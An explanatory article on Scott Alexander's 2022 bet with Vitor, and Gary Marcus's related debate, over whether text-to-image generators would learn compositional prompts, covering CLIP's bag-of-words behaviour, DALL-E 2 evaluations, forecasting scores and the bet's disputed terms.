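# Bets and forecasts on whether image generators would learn to follow compositional prompts

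## What a compositional prompt asks for, and how bets and forecasts are scored

Text-to-image generators are programs that produce a picture from a written prompt. A prompt is compositional when its meaning depends on how its parts fit together as well as on which things it names. An example is "a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid on the right". In 2022 the best-known generators often drew all the things in such a prompt but combined them wrongly, and people disagreed about whether ordinary progress would fix this. The blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that generators would manage a short list of such prompts by June 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the bet was a poor test of the underlying problem, and users of forecasting platforms estimated the probability of related milestones.

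### What the picture has to get right

The example comes from Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a 2022 post in which Alexander used a slightly longer version to show a weakness of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator of that spring. A correct picture meets eight conditions:

- It contains a sphere, a cube and a pyramid.
- The sphere is red, the cube blue and the pyramid yellow. Researchers call this binding: each property has to attach to the right object.
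- The sphere rests on the cube, and the pyramid stands on the right. These are relations between objects.

Relations can also be actions. *T2I-CompBench*, a collection of test prompts by Huang, Sun and colleagues, lists "A woman is holding a yoga mat" under relationships, along with "A book on the left of a bird".

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, write a similar prompt, "a blue cube on a red sphere", as a logical formula. There must exist a c and an s such that c is a cube, s is a sphere, c is blue, s is red, and On(c, s) holds. They define "on" for a flat picture to mean that the bottom edge of the cube lies within a small distance of the top edge of the sphere and the two overlap horizontally. Only On(c, s) involves both objects, and it is the hardest condition for models to satisfy. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*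 (2025) lists several ways an image can fail it: objects in the wrong place, objects missing altogether (a request for a vase above a fire hydrant yields no vase), and two objects fused into one.

Counting is a separate requirement. The prompt "exactly five roses" has one kind of object, no colours and no relations, yet a picture of four perfect roses fails it. Vatsa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to generators having no explicit counting step. In the benchmarks they surveyed, errors grew as the requested number raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the number multiplied the errors by roughly 2.3 to 2.8.

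All the conditions have to hold in the same image, which makes long prompts much harder than their parts. If a generator met each of the eight conditions 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Vatsa and colleagues give an example in which a model handles counting, spatial relations and negation ("no flowers") correctly 70% of the time each. If the three were independent, the model would get all of them right 34% of the time, but they expect the demands to interfere with one another and lower the joint rate to about 20%. These percentages are illustrative and were not measured on any model.

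### How a generator turns words into a picture

Most image generators in 2022 were diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) describes three parts of a typical recent design. A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers. A large neural network, the diffusion transformer, produces the picture in a compressed form. A codec translates between this form and ordinary pixels.

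The network learns from captioned images. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which training mixes a real image x with random noise ε in the proportion (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the mixture and the caption and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predictions backwards in small steps. At each step, the network uses the encoder's numbers for the words to compute every patch of the picture. Other designs exist, such as Google's Parti, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.

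The prompt affects the picture only through the encoder's numbers. If those numbers represent red, blue, sphere and cube but not which color goes with which shape, the network can draw both shapes well but lacks the information to give each the right color. Researchers call such an encoder a bag of words because it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

CLIP, the text encoder in many early generators, came close to treating a caption as an unordered list of words. Its training rewards it for matching images to their captions, and for most photographs a list of the contents is enough to find the right caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested whether CLIP could identify the correct order of the objects in a relation. It scored 56% on spatial relations, generally no better than chance. The later *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words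 Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) narrows the problem to how CLIP compares text with images.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect by training small generators from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, they represented each word as a fixed random list of numbers with no information about its position in the sentence, so the network could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". It got colours right in about 90% of images and shapes in 86%, but matched colours to the correct shapes, known as binding, in only 42% and got the relation right in 21%. Adding word positions raised binding to 86% and relations to 84%. The models that learned the task all learned colours first, then shapes, then binding, and relations last.

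One possible remedy is an encoder that keeps sentence structure. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* suggested that Google's Imagen did better on compositional tests because it used T5, a language model's encoder. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, but Hemmat and colleagues report that wrong binding, inverted relations and wrong counts persist. They argue that the sentence structure now reaches the network, but that ordinary training does not directly reward linking it to the layout of the picture. When they trained small generators with an extra signal meant to create that link, the gains were largest on binding, relations and prompts with several objects. This supports their explanation but is little evidence of how often the largest commercial systems fail.

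*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of one generator's internals, fits the same account. It found features for "left" and "right" that activate on those words whichever object they describe. With the prompt "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", strongly lowering the "left" feature produced a mirror image of the scene.

### Compositionality, and three claims about it

The word "compositionality" comes from the study of language. The standard formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses as its reference point, is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole expression means. Linguists value the principle because it would explain how people understand sentences they have never encountered. In *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) give the example of someone who knows what "the kitten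 sleeps" means and how "kitten" relates to "puppy", and who therefore also knows what "the puppy sleeps" means.

Marcus uses "compositionality" in the linguists' sense and applies it to pictures. In a 2022 essay with Elliot Murphy, *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know*, he distinguishes it from what a photo editor calls compositing. If a program is given "a blue cube on top of a red cube" and draws both cubes with the red one on top, it has composited the elements but lost the relation between them.

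People have drawn conclusions of very different strength when a generator produces the right picture. The weakest is that the generator passes specific prompts. Anyone with access can check this by running the prompts and looking at the pictures, and a bet on a fixed list of prompts settles only this conclusion.

The claim that a generator follows new prompts reliably is bigger, and testing it requires prompts that the developers have not seen. It also requires measuring the share of single images that are fully correct, since a generator with a low success rate can still succeed once in many attempts. Prompts that have been public for years are poor evidence because, as Marcus points out in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, any prompt in circulation may end up in the training data, along with variants that a company makes on purpose. A system can also be fragile without such contamination.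 One of the small generators that Wang and colleagues trained used T5 and got the relation right in 81% of images for prompts of the form "red square is above blue circle". Adding "the" before the second object cut that to 50%. The same change took a generator that used simple word vectors and positions from 84% to 86%.

The claim that a generator understands its prompts goes further still. In his May 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus distinguishes between whether a skilled user can coax a given picture out of a system and whether the system has a deep understanding of language. He argues that if a system draws the picture for one wording but fails on another equally sensible one, it can hardly understand the wording it fails on. Nefdt and Potts offer more precise terms, developed for human language. They use "outcome compositionality" when the inputs and outputs look compositional,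 and "process compositionality" when the system actually computes the whole from the parts.

The two generators in the "the" experiment scored nearly the same on the familiar wording, but the model with simple word vectors took the relation from the relation word itself, while the T5 model recovered it mostly from the numbers for the second shape. Correct pictures alone would not have shown this difference. Someone who only wants usable illustrations may just need a generator to be reliable on new prompts. None of the bets or forecasts here had terms that could settle whether a machine understands.

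### Bets, markets and Metaculus questions

For their private bet, Alexander and Vitor wrote down a date, five prompts, the number of images for each prompt and the pass mark. They did not name a neutral judge, and Alexander judged the doubtful images himself when he first ran the prompts.

It is often unclear whether a picture matches its prompt. If a generator draws the pyramid to the right of the cube but far behind it, or leaves a small gap under the sphere, one party can sincerely call the picture a pass and the other a failure. Written criteria reduce such disputes, and a judge with no stake in the outcome decides the rest. The ruling on how a bet or forecasting question came out is called its resolution.

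In a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. A share might pay $1 if a generator passes a certain test by a certain date and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying below 70 cents and selling above it. Trading therefore moves the price towards the traders' combined estimate, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% probability. Manifold, a site with many questions on AI, runs mainly on play money. The person who wrote a Manifold question usually decides which shares pay out, so traders have to predict that person's judgment as well as the technology's progress.

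Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, state probabilities directly instead of trading shares. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Using a median limits the effect of a single outlier. In a simplified example from the site's guide, two users' forecasts of 80% and 60% give a community prediction of 70%. When a third user enters 20%, the prediction falls to 60%, whereas a plain average would fall to 53%.

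The guide compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Only the site's administrators can resolve a public question. Besides resolving it Yes or No, they can call it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Annulment is fairly common even with professional editing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts its historical rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

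### Scoring a probability

A bet has a winner, but a probability such as 80% is neither simply right nor simply wrong, and it needs a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. With invented numbers:

- Forecast 80%, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast 80%, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

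Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than forecasting 50% on every question. The Metaculus community prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

Squaring the difference gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it expects an average score of 0.16. Reporting 95% to look decisive would worsen the expected score to about 0.18, because the rare misses add so much to it. Simpler rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six would do better on average by claiming 5% than by giving the true 17%. For its own rankings, Metaculus uses a logarithmic score,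 which also rewards honest reports but penalizes confident errors more severely.

Calibration is a different property. Forecasts are well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* puts it. That alone does not make them useful. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, so a forecaster who answered 30% to everything would be well calibrated overall while knowing nothing about any particular question. The forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.21, only slightly better than the score for answering 50% every time.

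A single result provides almost no evidence about calibration, because an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. Bosse and colleagues note that telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one requires outcomes from many questions. Those questions should also be reasonably independent. If one new model settles five questions about image generators in the same week, the five outcomes may provide little more evidence than one would.

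## The failures of early 2022 and the argument over their cause

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of users in April 2022. Its pictures were strikingly good, but OpenAI's own paper included a prompt that the model handled badly, "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Outsiders soon found many more such prompts. By June they were arguing about whether the fault lay in one replaceable component or in the whole approach.

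### How often DALL-E 2 failed

About a week after DALL-E 2's release, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried fourteen captions that they expected to be difficult. Davis and Aaronson are computer scientists, and Aaronson was the one with access to the model. DALL-E 2 returned ten images per caption, and the three judged the images themselves. Five captions produced at least one image that satisfied the whole request, but no caption produced ten that did.

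When a caption named two or three things, the pictures almost always contained all of them. A requested property generally appeared too, though sometimes on the wrong object. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and a creature with many legs, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly.

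The score of five is somewhat generous. In their notes, the authors accept the results for only three captions without reservation. One image in ten was right for a flowered basketball in front of a similar one, one in ten for an elephant half hidden by a tree, and six in ten for a couple in evening dress caught in the rain without umbrellas. The other two successes must come from three captions where the notes record a flaw or a doubt, such as seven pieces of pear that could hardly have come from a single pear. Results also varied between runs. When the authors asked for the rain scene as an oil painting, five images in ten were right in one run and two in another, probably with the same wording.

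Marcus and colleagues noted that the right way to score such a system depends on its use. An illustrator who chooses from ten candidates cares about the best one, while a safety-critical application needs nearly every output to be right. DALL-E 2 did passably by the first standard and badly by the second. Alexander and Vitor later used the first standard for their bet.

A longer informal test had similar results. For *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Swimmer963 spent probably dozens of hours with the system. When given a plain list of eight household things, from a box to a ceiling fan, DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven and arranged them sensibly in a room. But it mixed up the traits of two characters with different ages and hair colours, and it even blended Captain America with Iron Man. It correctly drew pairs that differed in exactly one trait, such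 as a man and a woman. Swimmer963 pointed out that random assignment of traits would also explain this, because either assignment produces one man and one woman.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) had 169 online participants, rather than the experimenters, judge whether images matched their prompts. The two Harvard psychologists chose fifteen basic relations from research on language, perception and child development. Eight were physical, such as "in", "under" and "tied to", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing", "touching" and "helping". For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of twelve objects and agents. This gave 75 bare prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", with eighteen images for each, or 1,350 in total. Each participant looked at the full grid of images for each of ten prompts and selected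 every image that matched.

On average, participants accepted the images 22.2% of the time. The rate was 28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical relations. "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, but acceptance ranged from 87% for "a child touching a bowl" to 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". If DALL-E 2 had a general grasp of touching, its success should not depend so heavily on the nouns. Conwell and Ullman suspected that it was reproducing familiar scenes, since it also easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They also suspected that the scores for agents were too high, because a viewer who sees two robots side by side under the word "helping" can usually imagine how one might be helping the other.

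The study has no human-drawn pictures for comparison, so it is unclear how many participants would have accepted a competent drawing of, say, a man hindering an iguana. This matters little for "on" and "under", where people readily agree. The study also tested only one model. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with DALL-E 3 and reports higher agreement for every relation, with averages above 80% for "on", "near" and "in".

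### Why CLIP was a weak foundation

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP to connect captions with pictures, and another test from April 2022 examined CLIP itself. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could match captions to existing images. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, for instance three people and two windows against two people and three windows. An item allows four pairings of a caption with an image, two right and two wrong, and Marcus's figure of 1,600 items counts these pairings.

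A model scores how well each image matches each caption. To pass an item on images, it must score the right image higher for both captions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. CLIP passed 10.5% of items and crowd workers passed 88.5%. CLIP did somewhat better at choosing the right caption for each image, passing 30.75% of items against the same 25% for guessing. To pass both ways, a model must score both right pairings above both wrong ones. Random scores would do that one time in six, while CLIP did it on 8% of items and crowd workers on 85.5%. CLIP could fall below chance because a model that favours the same image for both captions always fails the item, while random guessing sometimes passes.

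Some items are hard for reasons other than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Even if no item falls into both groups, about two thirds of the test has neither difficulty.

The route from CLIP's training to DALL-E 2's mistakes has four steps:

1. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pushes the embedding of each caption towards that of its own image and away from those of the other images in the same batch.
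2. Few batches contain two images with the same things in different arrangements, so a bag of words is usually enough to find the match.
3. In DALL-E 2, a network called the prior takes the caption and its CLIP embedding and produces an embedding for an image that does not exist yet. A second network, the decoder, draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels to fit that embedding. Two more networks enlarge the picture without using the caption.
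4. If the image embedding leaves the binding unclear, the decoder may colour the wrong cube red.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the system, gives the model as P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) P(z|y), where y is the caption, z is the image embedding and x is the picture. The decoder receives the caption directly as well as the image embedding. The OpenAI team had kept this second route hoping it would supply what CLIP missed, including binding, but found that it helped little.

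There is good evidence for the second step. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, researchers shuffled the words of captions and had CLIP and similar models find the matching images. Most models lost only a little accuracy. The researchers then trained CLIP further, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers, such as one in which the zebra rather than the horse eats the grass. Its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%. An encoder of this type can therefore learn much more about word order when its training requires it.

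For the fourth step, Ramesh and colleagues encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, and the new versions often mixed up which object had which colour. Because this test starts from a picture, a misread sentence cannot explain the errors. GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that does not use a CLIP embedding, did better on the two cubes. DALL-E 2 gained variety in exchange. Human judges found its images more diverse than GLIDE's in about 70% of comparisons, but a better match to the caption in only about 45%.

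Later work complicates the claim that the embedding lacks the information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that a simple classifier, using only CLIP's embedding of an image with two coloured shapes, could identify the colour of a given shape 96% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Yet CLIP scored the right caption above one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. The embedding contained the information, but CLIP's comparison of text and image made almost no use of it. If the same was true of the CLIP inside DALL-E 2, its errors were partly due to the networks that failed to extract that information.

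Comparisons between generators also suggest that the text encoder was only part of the cause. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), CLIP was no better than chance at matching properties to objects, while Imagen and Stable Diffusion sometimes succeeded, even though Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. The same paper cites a finding that Imagen got worse at colours and positions when CLIP's encoder replaced its own. Four years after DALL-E 2, *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) still lists CLIP's poor binding of properties to objects as a limitation of its own method.

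### Stained glass, and a horse on an astronaut

Alexander ran into these problems while trying to decorate his windows. In a May 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, he described using a friend's access to DALL-E 2 to design twelve stained-glass panels on the virtues of rationality. The model easily produced Charles Darwin studying finches. For the virtue of scholarship, Alexander wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. None of the pictures included the key. DALL-E 2 also drew a stained-glass window in the library instead of drawing the whole scene as stained glass, and it made Elbakyan look like a Goth, which Alexander blamed on the raven.

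Alexander had similar trouble with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. The images of Brahe alone with his telescope looked good, but nobody would have recognized him, so Alexander added Brahe's pet moose. The style became more modern and Brahe began to resemble Santa Claus. Alexander suspected the moose was the cause, and when he changed it to a reindeer, Brahe acquired a red and white cap. He concluded that every object in a prompt influenced everything else in the picture, and that DALL-E 2 could not separate style from subject. This is a broader kind of binding failure, since "stained glass" should apply to the whole picture and nothing in the prompt called for red. Alexander worked by trial and error and showed only three of every ten images, so his examples don't establish how often the problem occurred.

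He guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of these problems, perhaps after a few months of research, and he refused to call them inherent to AI art.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made a more technical case for the same view in a comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*. Gwern argued that CLIP gave the rest of the system a faulty encoding of the prompt, which no later stage could repair. CLIP's text encoder was small, with about 60 million parameters in the base version, and had learned English from short image captions. Existing language models were more than a thousand times larger and had learned from ordinary text, so Gwern expected that connecting one to an image generator would fix much of the trouble without a new architecture. In May, Google presented Imagen, which used a T5 encoder, and Gwern took its better results on composition as strong support.

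Marcus drew the opposite lesson from Imagen. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus observed that it drew an astronaut riding a horse beautifully but failed in all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders of the system argued that the training pictures contained nothing of the kind, or that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, showed that Imagen could draw the scene if the prompt described it in the right way. Marcus took this as ruling out both explanations. Since Imagen could draw the picture, the problem had to be in how it connected the words to the picture. That problem also cast doubt on the successes, because a program could get the ordinary version right without using the grammar, by picking out "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" and drawing the usual arrangement.

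Marcus expected the problem to persist because of how the models processed prompts. Linguists derive the meaning of a sentence from a tree that shows which words belong together and who does what to whom. DALL-E 2 and Imagen both treated the prompt as a string and had no step for building such a tree, and a larger encoder of the same kind would not add one. Marcus also cited a prompt from a Berkeley laboratory for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen left out the grey cube and put the cone on a blue cube.

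Marcus admitted that he had little evidence to work from, since Google had not let him try the system. His argument from the special wording is also inconclusive, because a more explicit prompt may succeed by outweighing a strong expectation, learned from the training data, that people ride horses. His point about keywords holds under either explanation, because the word order of the plain sentence had too little influence on the picture.

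The structural argument has held up less well. The small generators that Wang and colleagues trained also had no tree-building step, yet they usually got simple relations right once they had word positions. Prompts that simple evidently don't require an explicit tree, although the T5 version had trouble when "the" was added, which is the sort of fragility Marcus had in mind.

### The essays of June 2022

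Vitor thought the stained-glass post was too optimistic. In Vitor's view, image generators made these mistakes because they lacked an internal model of the world, and language models failed in the same way whenever a request left little room for interpretation. Vitor called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence, and offered to bet.

Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that he accepted because newer language models could already handle many of the prompts that earlier ones had failed. In January 2020, Marcus had published simple prompts that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 got wrong. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander ran nine such prompts on a recent version of its successor, GPT-3, and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on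 how strict he was. He then took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in a later article by Marcus and Davis, and the newer version scored four and a half. He kept the wording the same, and also tried a similar example each time to check that OpenAI had not simply patched the published ones.

He therefore predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much larger but otherwise little different, that solved all the problems he had encountered. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, and he allowed that human intelligence might well have an ingredient these systems lacked. But he argued that if a larger model of the same design stopped making a given mistake, that mistake had been poor evidence for the missing ingredient.

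Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that any given prompt was now more likely to get a right answer, but saw "zero qualitative change". He and Davis had never had proper access to the systems. Using other people's accounts, they had tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3 and fourteen on DALL-E 2. Marcus regarded these as samples of general weaknesses in physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He cared whether those weaknesses recurred, regardless of how the systems handled the specific prompts. He also raised the possibility of contamination, since the training data were secret.

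Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had tested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvements but never deterioration. Suppose a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random. If the same model is run again on the prompts it failed once, it will get about half of them right without having improved. When Davis went through the full set of questions from the article, he found fewer absurd answers and some new successes, but also some new failures, and a much smaller overall gain than he had expected. This weakens Alexander's tally, but not the evidence for the broader improvement, which Marcus accepted.

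Marcus offered a bet of his own: given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, because he also expected them to find many. A difficulty with Marcus's position is that a determined tester with unlimited prompts to try can find failures in almost any system, so finding some is little evidence that the underlying ability is absent. Alexander wanted to know what kind of problem no future model of this type could solve, and he thought Marcus had not named one.

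Alexander's positive case rested on scale. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. The human brain has a hundred trillion, by an estimate that Alexander himself called irresponsible. He found it odd to conclude from the failures of something a thousand times smaller that nothing of the kind could ever work. He also doubted that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. He thought the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and builds up layers of it until the deepest ones resemble logic. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. A single child is weak evidence, and Alexander described himself as close to 50–50 on the whole theory. He ended with five forecasts, which Marcus answered one by one. AGI, or artificial general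 intelligence, here means a system that most people would accept as generally intelligent.

| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague, because "deep learning" could cover hybrids |
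| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
| It will also need no shift to systems with hand-built symbolic reasoning | 66% | Took the bet; 80% that symbols will be needed |
| It will need no further paradigm shift of any kind | 40% | Took the bet; 90% that a shift will be needed |

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming proof, when he had said only that the failures of very large systems were evidence for trying something else. The two were closer than their tone suggested. Both thought a paradigm shift more likely than not, Alexander at 60% and Marcus at 90%. They disagreed more about symbolic reasoning, with Alexander at 34% and Marcus at 80%. Aaronson had urged Marcus to name tasks that even a GPT-10 would fail without new ideas. Marcus replied that if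 such a model could, just by being larger, read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, he would post a video admitting that he was wrong.

None of the five forecasts was about images. Alexander had said his main point was only that the next version of DALL-E would fix specific mistakes, and he doubted that Marcus much wanted to dispute this. Vitor did dispute it, and Alexander made the bet on images with him.

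## The terms of the June 2022 bet and how hard it was to win

Alexander and Vitor negotiated their bet in the comments under the stained-glass post on Astral Codex Ten. Vitor blamed DALL-E 2's mistakes on the lack of an internal world model, and had written there that truly solving the issue "seems AI-complete to me".

"AI-complete" is an informal term modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all the others. By analogy, a machine that solved one AI-complete problem would have the general intelligence needed to solve the rest. Nobody can prove that a task is AI-complete, so calling it that is a guess that no shortcut exists. If drawing any scene from its description is AI-complete, a program that could do it would have to know how ravens, shoulders and keys fit together in the world, and a program that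 knew that much could do most other things people do.

Vitor also doubted Alexander's record as a forecaster. Two years earlier, Alexander had suggested that language models would have about 100 trillion parameters by 2022. Alexander answered that he had called the guess irresponsible at the time, and that models with 10 trillion already existed. He added that newer systems had fixed almost every flaw in GPT-3 that people had called "AGI-complete". Vitor checked the 10-trillion figure and objected that those models were not dense networks like GPT. A dense network uses all its parameters on every input, so the parameter counts are hard to compare.

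### From one prompt to five

Alexander first offered $100 on a single scene, the woman in the library with the raven, to be drawn before 2025. He chose the date as longer than the "few months" of research he had predicted in his post and probably shorter than Vitor's "until AGI". Vitor wanted three passes out of five, on prompts of similar complexity from different domains that combined concepts in different ways. One suggestion was a scene with two interacting objects, each with two relevant properties. Alexander then wrote the prompts and these terms:

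- On 1 June 2025, the two would run the prompts on the best image generator of the day. Alexander would decide which one that was.
- The generator would make ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did.
- A prompt would count as passed if at least one of its ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander would win with three passes or more, and Vitor with fewer.
- The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on the blog.
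- If they disagreed, Gwern would judge. If Gwern declined, the job would go to someone called Cassander, and after that they would "figure something else out".
- If they could not get access to the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations. Unless both then agreed that one of them was obviously right, no money would change hands.

The clause about access was a real concern in 2022, when Google was not letting the public use Imagen.

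The bet's terms made Gwern the outside judge of any dispute, but Alexander's September 2022 post left out that clause, so the bet appears there to have had no outside judge. Gwern was not neutral on the underlying question, having already argued that a better text encoder would fix many of DALL-E 2's problems, which was close to Alexander's own view.

Sources give different figures for the stake. The original terms set it at $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for $100 in his July 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose paid raters judged images for the bet, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, without giving a source. The original terms are better evidence. The bet was at even money, so each presumably thought he had the better chance, but the odds are otherwise little guide to how confident they were.

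### What each prompt tests

Each prompt named a style and then a scene:

1. Stained glass: "a woman in a library", followed by "with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth"
2. Oil painting: "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
3. Digital art: a child riding through a desert on "a llama with a bell on its tail"
4. 3D render: "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick"
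5. Pixel art: "a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball"

The raven prompt has the longest chain of relations. The key has to be in the mouth of a raven on the woman's shoulder, and the style has to apply to the whole picture rather than to a window in the library. The wording is fairly clear because "its" rules out the woman's mouth, although one reader asked whether a library with a mouth would count.

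The llama prompt requires a child riding a llama, with a bell on a particular part of the animal's body. Bells on animals usually hang from the neck, so a generator that draws the most familiar picture will put the bell in the wrong place.

The cat and fox prompts test binding because the accessory has to go on the animal, although a person is the more usual wearer. The prompts are also ambiguous, and the terms of the bet do not resolve the ambiguity. "Wearing a top hat" could describe the man, and "wearing lipstick" could describe the astronaut. Attaching each phrase to the nearest noun gives the reading Alexander intended, but a sensible reader might think the writer had added the hat at the end and meant it for the man. When Surge AI asked raters in 2022 to compare two generators on a version of the cat prompt, some said their preference depended on who was supposed to wear the hat. In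 a later evaluation, Surge reported that its raters agreed the cat was the most likely wearer.

Because the prompt is ambiguous, a man in a top hat may be a reasonable response, which makes a failure weaker evidence. But the ambiguity was not the whole problem. A reader of Astral Codex Ten tried Craiyon, a small public generator, with a separate sentence stating that the cat was wearing the hat, and the man still wore it in all nine pictures. Alexander later said in the blog's comments that he had meant the grammar to be clear. He thought the prompts were difficult because generators tend to draw plausible scenes, in which people, not animals, wear lipstick.

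The basketball prompt is the only one with a colour, and it is a weak test of binding because only one object is supposed to be coloured. Even a model that ignored word order would have few other sensible scenes to draw from "farmer", "cathedral", "red" and "basketball". The prompt is still awkward to judge. Basketballs are normally orange, so someone has to decide how red the ball must be, and a farmer may look like anybody. Alexander also judged the setting, and refused to pass a DALL-E 2 image that put the farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

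It is less clear whether the style was part of "the scene", but the judges treated it that way. Some Surge raters marked pictures down for not looking like oil paintings or 3D renders, and Alexander later rejected a raven picture because it was not stained glass.

The list leaves out much of what was hard for generators. No prompt asks for a specific number of objects, and none mentions left or right, although Alexander's own illustration of the problem, with a red sphere and a blue cube, included a pyramid "on the right". No prompt has two objects with different colours that a generator could swap. The list also omits Vitor's suggested scene, which had two properties for each of two objects. Winoground pairs each caption with a reversed version, but no prompt on the list has a partner such as a cat looking at a man wearing a top hat. Without such pairs, a generator that always put the hat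 on the cat would pass.

### Robots in place of people

When Alexander had the prompts run on Imagen in September 2022, Google's rules did not allow it to draw people, so he replaced the people in them with robots. In 2025 he wrote that "we agreed" to this. Vitor replied in the comments that they had never agreed to it and Alexander had just done it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted that he had slightly shifted the terms without consulting Vitor and apologized.

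Replacing people with robots probably made the cat prompt easier. Pictures of men in top hats are common and pictures of robots in top hats are not, so a generator is less likely to put the hat on a robot instead of the cat. The reader who tested Craiyon got two correct pictures out of nine with "robot" and none with "man". But when another reader made eight pictures of the robot version with DALL-E 2, the robot wore the hat in every one. These samples are tiny. The swap may have made the farmer prompt harder. Alexander argued that a generator that had to draw a robot could hardly also make it look like a farmer, and he asked for some leniency there. The swap's effect on difficulty matters only for the early claim of victory, because the generators tested from 2024 on could draw people.

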